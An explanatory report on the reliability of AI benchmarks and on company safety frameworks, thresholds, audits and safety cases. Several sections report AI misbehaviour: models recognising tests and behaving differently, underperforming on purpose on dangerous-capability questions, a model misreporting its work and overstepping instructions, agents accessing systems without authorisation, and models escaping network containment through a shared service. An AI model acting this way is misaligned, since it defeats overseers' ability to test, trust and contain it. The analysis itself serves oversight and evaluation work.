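In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026), engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how computing resources affect a benchmark score. Few readers of a score would think to ask about this setting. The engineers used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that a model performs by typing commands into a computer. They kept the model, the scaffold and the tasks the same and changed only the resources available for each task, such as memory. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit.

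This was partly because fewer runs crashed. But between three times the recommended resources and no limit, crashes fell by only 1.6 points while successes rose by almost 4. On one statistical task, some models ran out of memory installing many standard software packages before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed much less memory. Tightening the limit therefore shifts the advantage from resource-heavy methods to economical ones. Both are reasonable to test, but the results appear under the same benchmark name.

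Grading can add errors of its own. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents. Agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of one set of airline-booking tasks. Some benchmarks also use a second AI model to play the customer, and the choice of that model changes the score.

Even an identical setup gives different results on different days. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified to measure how much the results vary.

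| What changed | Benchmark | Reported difference in score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% (GPT-5) and 15% (Kimi K2 Thinking) | Epoch AI |
| Software connection to the model | tau-bench (customer service) | 23 points, according to the developer MiniMax | Epoch AI |
| Model playing the customer | tau-bench | Up to 9 points | Caban |
| Computing resources | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 6 points | Anthropic |
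| Nothing, only a repeat run | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points | Bjarnason and colleagues |

Most of these differences are the largest that someone found, so a typical comparison is probably less distorted. They are still much larger than many of the leads that companies advertise. Anthropic's engineers advise skepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the setups match.

Caban argues that errors at successive stages compound. For example, if the tasks keep 70 percent of the valid signal, the simulated customer 80 percent and the grading 75 percent, only 42 percent is left. This calculation is a useful warning but not an estimate, since Caban calls the formula a heuristic and could not put a number on the grading stage for any of the benchmarks examined.

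A precise score can also fail to measure what its name suggests. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes their software projects accept, to review repairs for SWE-bench tasks from their own projects. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the repairs that passed the benchmark's tests. The tests measured whether a repair worked, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterward.

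### Reviews of benchmark validity

METR's question was about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is meant to. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined construct validity across the field in *Measuring what Matters*. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models.

About 78 percent of these papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness." Only 53 percent offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and only 16 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Benchmark designers often chose material because it was convenient. For example, a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators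 contains numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so it is weak evidence of how a model handles larger numbers.

Nearly every paper had some weakness, but so would most papers in any field if judged against a long checklist. The percentages are also approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics problems, to be a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. Problems arise when someone cites it as a measure of logical reasoning.

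Safety benchmarks have a further difficulty, because safety depends on how often something goes wrong in use and how bad the consequences are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81 percent tested only risks their designers had already defined, and 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

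Yu and colleagues combine one model's refusal rates with the frequency of each kind of request in real conversations, which a pass rate leaves out. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The last is the frequency of each kind of request multiplied by the share the model did not refuse.

| Type of request | Refused in the test | Requests per million in real use | Not refused, per million |
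|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

The products in the last two rows differ from those in the published table, apparently because of arithmetic slips there. The refusal rates look fairly similar, but the model would let through about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm. Someone still has to judge severity separately, since one harmful answer about suicide may matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

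*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 110 studies and groups their criticisms into nine issues, from poor documentation to commercial pressure. In one study, a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20 percent when images with drains were excluded. Another study found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Eriksson and colleagues deliberately collected papers that criticize benchmarks, so their review is a good catalog of what can go wrong but cannot show how often it does.

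In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code of practice that accompanies the AI Act. They used an AI model to classify the questions, after checking it against human experts on a sample of 597. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Only 31 concerned cyberattacks, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

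However, all the questions came from six benchmarks, most of which test general knowledge, common sense or social bias. The study left out dedicated tests of dangerous capabilities, including a set of biology tests that its own survey found OpenAI and Anthropic using. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialized and often confidential evaluations, but say these are not part of public accountability. The zero therefore shows that a company cannot meet the EU's requirements by reporting the usual scores, not that nobody tests for loss of control.

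The study's high figures also need to be read with care. It reports 88 percent coverage of "harmful manipulation" for the six benchmarks, mainly because it counts most factual questions as tests of a tendency to invent facts, and counts that tendency as part of manipulation. But a model's answers to factual questions about history, for example, are poor evidence about whether it can manipulate voters.

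### Contamination

A test is contaminated if a model has trained on its questions or answers, much as the pupils in Texarkana had practiced answers to the final test. OpenAI checked for contamination by using one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. All three could reproduce the original human-written repair, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. When given only the identification number of one task, Google's model recalled the task's description and solution.

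It is harder to say how much contamination raises a score. OpenAI first noticed the problem when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, and the best score on the benchmark had risen by 6.0 points in the preceding six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent. Contamination could in principle account for a gain of that size.

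Memorized answers may explain only some of the 31. On one task, the hidden tests required an option that the description did not mention, and the model remembered that a later version of the software had it. A well-informed programmer might have remembered that too, but the benchmark was meant to measure skill at repairing software, not knowledge of later versions.

### Saturation

A benchmark becomes saturated when the best models solve nearly all the tasks that could distinguish between them. Suppose two models both solve the same 180 of 200 questions, and one solves 12 of the remaining 20 while the other solves 8. Their scores are 96 and 94 percent, a difference of four questions.

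Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe the process with a simple model:

*s* = *q* + *b* + *e*/*B*,

where *s* is the score, *q* the true quality of the AI model, *b* a systematic bias such as contamination, *e* random error, and *B* the validity of the benchmark. As *B* falls, the error grows. *B* adds up the contributions of the individual questions, and a question contributes most when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. Questions that every model answers add nothing, and neither do questions that every model fails. Better models therefore wear out a fixed test even if nobody cheats, and the replacements cost more because only leading experts can write them.

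Flawed tasks lower the highest score a model can be expected to reach on a benchmark. Engineers working with OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its older models had often failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). If these were the only flawed tasks, a model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score 83.6 percent. The best score was already 80.9 percent, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

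In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with 731 public tasks. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review using AI agents found 200 broken tasks (27 percent) and a review by engineers found 249 (34 percent). In one task, the instructions showed a single space at the start of a line but the hidden tests required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

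The best model scored 80.3 percent, but at most 73 percent of the tasks were sound, or 66 percent by the engineers' count, so it must have passed broken tasks worth at least 8 to 14 points. Some of these tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. Even if it passed every broken task, it also solved sound ones worth at least 46 points, twice the entire score of eight months earlier. Unless contamination was severe, the models had improved a great deal. The benchmark was good enough to show this improvement, but not to compare two models near the top.

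### Selective reporting

A developer can run many tests in many ways and publish only the results it likes. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from identical runs had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. With that much random variation, a company that ran a benchmark five times and reported the best result would raise its score by about 1.7 points on average without improving its model.

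Companies' omissions are difficult to measure, but researchers can count their disclosures. Eriksson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which only 9 of 30 models came with a report on overlap between training and test data. In another study, only 4 of 24 prominent benchmarks provided scripts to reproduce their results.

Developers also choose different benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues listed 23 in the documents of five leading developers, and the five had only one in common, a general knowledge test called MMLU. Only two reported BBQ, a test for social bias. Companies may report different tests without cherry-picking, since their products differ and some tests go out of date. But a buyer who wants to compare all five on bias has no common measure, and cannot tell whether the other three ran BBQ and disliked the result.

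### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript and combined the answers into a rating of how much the transcript resembled a test.

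Given one test transcript and one real one, both drawn at random, the weakest models would give the test the higher rating about 76 percent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

Li and colleagues told the models to look for tests. Without that instruction, a model at work may never check whether it is being tested, so these figures do not mean that a model detects 89 percent of the tests it takes. The wording of the questions could also change a model's result by up to 8 points, and 11 percent of the variation in ratings of real conversations depended on which AI model had written the replies.

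Other researchers count how often models mention unprompted that they might be in a test. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 10 to 15 percent of behavioral audits, compared with 1 to 3 percent for earlier models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its own test environments. Both counts are lower bounds on how often models recognize a test, since a model can recognize one without mentioning it. The gap suggests the rate depends heavily on how artificial a test looks.

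Models can behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that covert misbehavior increased when thoughts about being tested were removed from a model's reasoning and decreased when such thoughts were added.

A good test result is weaker evidence if a model can recognize the test and behave well in response. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and has a test that would expose such a model half the time. If the model passes, the chance falls to 5.3 percent. Now suppose a model that would misbehave has an 80 percent chance of recognizing the test, and behaves well whenever it does. The test would then expose it only 10 percent of the time, and a pass would lower the chance only to 9.1 percent.

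Adding more tests of the same kind barely lowers the chance. Passing ten independent tests that the model could not recognize would lower it to about 0.01 percent. But if the ten are so alike that the model recognizes either all or none of them, passing all ten still leaves the chance at 8.2 percent. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, faced this problem when it examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The 2026 review reports that Apollo saw so much evaluation awareness that it thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

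Evaluators cannot correct for models' awareness of being tested by subtracting a fixed amount from their scores, because that awareness sometimes makes a model look worse. In one experiment described in the review, researchers rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, and deceptive answers became about 25 percent less common. The more recognizable tests had made the models look worse than they probably were.

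### Incentives in two directions

Developers want high scores on tests of usefulness, which attract customers and investors. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to do well on a single benchmark. Developers also want high scores for good behavior, such as refusing harmful requests. But they have an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Eriksson and colleagues note that a company might understate its model's abilities to avoid regulation.

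A company could give a misleading picture of its model without faking any scores. A weak scaffold can lower a score by 11 or 15 percent, and a strict memory limit can lower it by several more points. If a developer spends months improving the setup for its advertised coding score and an afternoon on the setup for its biological weapons test, its report will make the model look impressive at coding and harmless.

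Officials should believe some scores more readily than others. A developer that reports a high score on a dangerous ability is giving evidence against its own interest, so the main doubt is whether the task resembles a real threat. A low score needs much more support. The developer should show that capable people tried hard to get a high one, with good tools and enough attempts. When a developer advertises a coding score, a high score is the one that needs support, and the developer should show that it did not let the test leak into its training data, pick the best run or tune the setup to the tasks.

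Some abilities, such as finding flaws in software, are attractive to companies that want to fix the flaws and dangerous in the hands of people who want to exploit them. A developer that advertises its model's excellence at finding flaws will find it awkward to report that the model is weak at exploiting them. This is a helpful but unreliable check against understating dangerous abilities. A 2024 experiment cited by Eriksson and colleagues found that models could follow instructions to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on harmless ones.

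### The measurement trap

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Gasser and co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, makes the most general argument against relying on scores. It starts from Goodhart's law and argues that AI makes the problem worse because the tests belong to the same competitive system as the models. Developers organize their work around benchmarks, and what they learn from a test shapes the next model. Better tests may slow the decline in the scores' value as evidence, but the essay treats that decline as inevitable.

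Volkswagen engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. Some argue that an AI model could likewise learn to behave differently during a test, even if no one intended it to.

They propose three main remedies:

- Several measures that constrain each other, instead of one combined score. In automated hiring, for instance, one measure would track whether the system finds suitable candidates, another whether it selects different groups at equal rates, and a third whether it works for applicants from different backgrounds.
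- Scheduled expiry. Every major evaluation framework would lapse unless someone showed that it was still valid.
- Regular review of the tests themselves, by people with different incentives. Warning signs would include sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best models, and scores that rise without any improvement in real use.

The case for using several measures is strong. A model can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, but it would then fail a test of usefulness. Using several measures gives less protection when one trick improves all the scores. A model that recognizes tests, for example, might be helpful, honest and harmless in every test but not in ordinary use.

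The essay overstates how directly models adapt to evaluations. It says that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is going on, and that nothing stands between the test and the adaptation. Ordinarily, a model does not learn from taking a test, and it changes only if the developer later trains it on the questions, on similar ones, or toward a better score. An evaluator can therefore make adaptation much harder by keeping the questions from the developer.

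### Private, refreshed and independent tests

This is the basis of the main reply to the measurement trap, that tests keep their value if evaluators hold the questions private, replace them regularly and run the tests themselves. Each measure deals with a different problem.

Private questions reduce contamination. OpenAI now favors tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade, although they cost more. But privacy is hard to keep. Epoch AI points out that evaluators may avoid running private tests through a developer's own servers, where the model often works best, because the guarantees about data security are weaker. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Reviewers found some 200 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro because they could read them.

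Updating a benchmark's questions deals with saturation but makes scores harder to compare over time. In 2026, Terminal-Bench released version 4.0, with computing resources recalibrated based on the method that Anthropic's engineers had published. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the new version dropped eight of the 74 tasks and revised 20. As with the Hamlet Evaluation System, a change in the questions can look like a change in what they measure, so evaluators have to run old models on the new version before they can compare years. With only 66 tasks left, each one also affects the score by about 1.5 points.

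Independent evaluators have less reason to choose flattering results. For example, the Center for AI Safety ran every model with the same scaffold in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The shared scaffold made the comparison fairer but could not fix the tasks that OpenAI later found to be broken.

None of these measures by itself stops a model from recognizing a test, since a secret question can look just as artificial as a public one. Making tests more realistic helps more. The 2026 review of evaluation awareness reports that when OpenAI built tests from real user conversations, with identifying details removed, models could barely distinguish them from actual use. This method works best for testing everyday behavior, because ordinary conversations include few of the rare, dangerous situations that worry regulators most.

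The reply rebuts the pessimistic reading of the trap, in which every score soon becomes worthless. SWE-Bench Pro showed real progress even though nearly a third of its tasks were broken, and careful evaluators could have learned more from a better test. But the reply also depends on the third remedy in Gasser and co-authors' essay, because someone has to find out when a private test has leaked or a new one is broken. In the SWE-bench cases, this took detailed audits in which at least five engineers examined each disputed task.

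A benchmark's expiry date should probably depend on results instead of the calendar. SWE-Bench Pro went from difficult to nearly saturated in eight months, so an annual review could have come too late. A test might stay useful for years if models improve on it slowly. A rule could require a review whenever the best score passes a threshold, such as 70 percent, or the leading models score within the margin of error of each other.

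Esposito and Zhang propose keeping current questions secret. So that others don't have to trust the question writers, the procedures for writing, checking and scoring questions would be public, and an independent body would oversee the work. Evaluators could also publish retired questions so that outsiders could look for mistakes like the extra space. They want public money to pay for this, because a company that maintains a good test bears the whole cost while its competitors, customers and regulators share the benefit.

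## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

A company that finds a dangerous ability in one of its models has to decide how to respond, often with a launch date approaching. Companies write safety frameworks to settle part of that decision in advance. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind became the third in May 2024, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version of that company's framework.

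Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds for each kind of danger. OpenAI defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could create unprecedented ones. A model with a High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability needs them during development too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) uses similar thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies less on fixed thresholds than earlier versions did.

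### Astra and the cybersecurity threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and two later announcements let readers follow the decision from the written threshold to the safeguards.

| Step | What happened with Astra | What decided it |
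|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | People, in advance |
| Tests | OpenAI ran internal evaluations of programming and hacking | Scores, on tests that people chose |
| Judgment | OpenAI combined the results with expert assessments and concluded that it could not rule out a Critical capability | People |
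| Safeguards | OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, restricted its access to networks and monitored its actions | The framework required safeguards, and people judged which were sufficient |

The written threshold contains no number. If a model broke into 12 of 40 test systems, experts would still have to decide whether 12 counts as "many" and whether the systems were as well protected as those of a real bank or power company. The August announcement did not include Astra's scores, so outsiders could not check either judgment.

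OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees their decisions. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, argues that this is a weak commitment without a clear standard for how sure the company must be that the safeguards work.

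Even so, the threshold was expensive for OpenAI, which stopped any work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on the latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that monitoring a model takes about 20 percent as much computation as running it.

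On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first model to do so. Crossing this highest threshold did not forbid a release but changed its conditions, and OpenAI still planned to release Astra with stronger safeguards.

### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic had faced a similar uncertainty in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarizes the version the company had adopted in October 2024. Models needed a basic set of safeguards, called ASL-2, until they crossed a capability threshold that triggered the stricter ASL-3. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

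No one can measure that ability directly, so Anthropic used several tests, including an experiment in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards. The plans scored an average of 25 percent with the internet alone, 42 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63 percent with Claude Opus 4, about two and a half times the internet-only score.

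A good written plan is only a proxy for a weapon, because someone who can describe a laboratory procedure may still fail to carry it out. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2. The new safeguards included stronger protection against model theft, and smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that detect and block dangerous exchanges.

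"Cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer safeguards. A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of the safeguards, and *H* the expected harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth their cost when

*p* > *C* / *H*.

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of the safeguards, a company should apply them whenever the probability of harm, *p*, is above 2 percent. If it waited for proof, say a *p* of 95 percent, it would knowingly take a bad risk whenever *p* was between 2 and 95 percent. The experiment's scores help someone estimate *p*, but they don't measure it directly.

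This standard also makes small errors in the tests less important. If Opus 4 had raised the average score by a factor of 2.2 or 2.8, Anthropic could still hardly have been confident that the model was below the threshold. The evidence Anthropic published does not show that its judgment was correct, but it gives outsiders specific choices to dispute, such as how the plans were scored or whether to use written plans at all.

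### From fixed rules to published judgments

The same formula helps explain why Anthropic later changed its policy. ASL-3 cost money and blocked some harmless questions, but the company could put it in place and still release the model. The first version of the policy also contained a promise that could have been much more burdensome. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

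If a long pause costs 25 times as much as ASL-3 and the expected harm stays the same, a company should pause only when *p* is above 50 percent, which makes "cannot rule out" far too cautious a standard. But the expected harm probably rises too, because the higher levels cover more dangerous models. If it also rises 25-fold, the company should still pause when *p* is above 2 percent.

Anthropic replaced much of this structure with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, lists three reasons: the capability thresholds were less clear than expected, government regulation was moving slowly, and a company could hardly meet the requirements for the higher levels on its own. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the biggest structural change is that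 the policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The current version includes a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports, with rules on which outsiders may review the reports and what access they get. The company has replaced a fairly clear promise with more disclosure. This is easier to defend for the vague thresholds than for the pause. Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold gives a company a reason to publish its reasoning, but is not in itself a reason to continue rather than pause.

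OpenAI's framework also became more flexible. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium risk." Under version 2, it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The second condition depends on a rival's actions, which no test of OpenAI's model can measure. Anthropic's current policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

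A clause that lets a company release a dangerous model once a rival has released a similar one is defensible, because keeping the second model off the market may prevent little extra harm. But two companies with the same clause can each treat the other's release as permission, and someone has to decide whether the models are similar.

Google DeepMind now uses a broader assessment alongside thresholds when making decisions. The company describes early-warning tests followed by a "holistic" review of a model's capabilities and an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. According to the analysis of version 3.1, these are an improvement, but the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

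### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October 2026 but announced on September 28 that it would not release it. The model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without human help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). According to Jain, the model did worse than its predecessor on two kinds of alignment test. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also overstepped its instructions more, continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

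Neither problem is the kind of dangerous capability that the Preparedness Framework's thresholds describe. OpenAI was willing to release, with the right safeguards, a model that could break into well-protected systems, but it shelved a model that was too likely to do things nobody had asked for. This makes sense because classifiers and identity checks can keep a dangerous ability away from most criminals, but they help less when an honest customer gives the model access to a company's files and the model misuses that access.

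Comparing a model with its predecessor also avoids some of the problems with an absolute pass mark. If a test exaggerates deception equally for both models, the exaggeration cancels out. But the comparison would be misleading if one model recognized tests more often than the other. The comparison also sets a low standard if the predecessor behaved badly.

There is less public evidence than for Claude Opus 4. Jain described the two problems and the direction of the change, but outsiders cannot tell from this how much worse the model was or where OpenAI had set its limit. The decision is some evidence, because a company seldom gains by announcing that its new model is more deceptive than the old one. But OpenAI had other reasons to look careful that week. It had recently disclosed that its AI agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and its president was due at a White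 House event on AI the next day.

### The model that nobody planned to release

An earlier incident exposed a larger gap in the thresholds. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. It was about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, not Critical, for cybersecurity.

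A rule about releases could not have prevented the break-in, which happened during an internal test of cybersecurity skills. The framework required safeguards during development only for Critical models. Measuring how well a model can attack computers requires letting it attack them, so the test needs safeguards before the result is known.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed to go beyond the current framework. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools and involved models at least as capable as Sol. This brought back a threshold, but a much lower one that applied before release.

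### What the law adds to a company's promise

GovAI says the company frameworks provided a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers were therefore partly writing into law what the leading companies already did.

Under SB 53, a large developer must explain how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what thresholds it uses, and how it reduces the risks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. But the developer chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that no longer wants to keep a commitment may therefore find it safer to revise it openly than to break it.

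Signing the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define levels of systemic risk, usually in terms of capabilities, and decide which levels would be unacceptable. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model, explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. For the most dangerous models, they normally also need outside evaluators. The Commission can challenge the reasoning in these reports, whereas in California the main question is whether a company followed its own document.

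OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet both sets of duties. It covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the danger is that a model might escape oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework's definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Model tests don't measure these outcomes directly, so someone still has to estimate the chance of a disaster from results such as a score on a biology test.

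### Auditors by December 31

The federal government has used persuasion instead of a statute. On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

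The accord had no dates until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed to:

- By December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor model safety, hires an outside auditor and announces a timetable for its technical controls.
- By January 31, 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance.

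The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could use that month to help make the standards testable, or could arrive too late to influence them. Because the standards are internal, two auditors might approve quite different levels of safety. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord is more about the problems of July and September than about the capability thresholds. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models do not access technical systems "in unexpected ways." An auditor can look for such access in records of a model's actions without first agreeing on how capable the model is.

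A company that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer a lenient one. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but they work under professional standards and can lose their licenses. In September OpenAI announced support for two California bills that could help, one on the infrastructure for independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors. In the same statement, it called for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities.

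### Safety cases

Even a good auditor needs something specific to examine. One candidate is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

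Google DeepMind already requires something similar. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks company policies, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before the company can deploy a model widely.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, provides much of the material for such an argument. It divides a model's life into three stages, and a model has to pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before moving to the next one. The Japanese report describes what OpenAI relies on at each stage:

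| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees, in their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | The public | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment to prevent harm during training, so its argument for the research stage depends on keeping the model contained. In a simplified safety case, OpenAI might claim that it can train the model for another month without harming anyone outside the company, and give two reasons. First, three separate barriers keep the model from reaching the internet. The evidence is that OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get through these barriers and report any weakness. Second, if the model does get out, the company will notice and stop it. The evidence is that monitors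 watch everything the model produces, and a central system can cut off its output within 35 seconds of an order.

A pass mark on a hacking test would apply only to the model. The safety case also covers the barriers, the monitors and the staff, so a company could accept a more capable model in a stronger enclosure. It also exposes the assumptions its argument depends on, such as whether the barriers fail independently. Suppose each of three barriers stops nine escape attempts in ten. If they fail independently, 0.1 percent of attempts get past all three. But if a single flaw opens all three in 2 percent of attempts, about 2.1 percent get through, 21 times as many.

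In the July incident, OpenAI's models used a single internal service, which supplied software components to researchers, to reach the internet and to pass messages between agents that were supposed to be separate. A reviewer might have found this shared dependency by asking which parts the barriers had in common. OpenAI has since removed vulnerable shared services and redesigned its controls so that compromising one service should not be enough to bypass them.

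Within a safety case, some decisions can still be automatic. OpenAI's system now stops the work and calls the security team if its monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. This automatic trigger is reasonable because a false alarm wastes some computing time, while a missed escape could do much more harm. Deciding whether a model is aligned enough to leave the research stage still requires judgment.

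### Can outsiders break the argument?

The obvious objection to safety cases is that a company can build the argument backward from the conclusion it wants. It chooses the claims, the evidence and usually the reviewers, and it may have spent a fortune on the model by the time the reviewers meet. A failed safety case is also harder to spot than a missed pass mark, because the company can keep adding to a weak argument.

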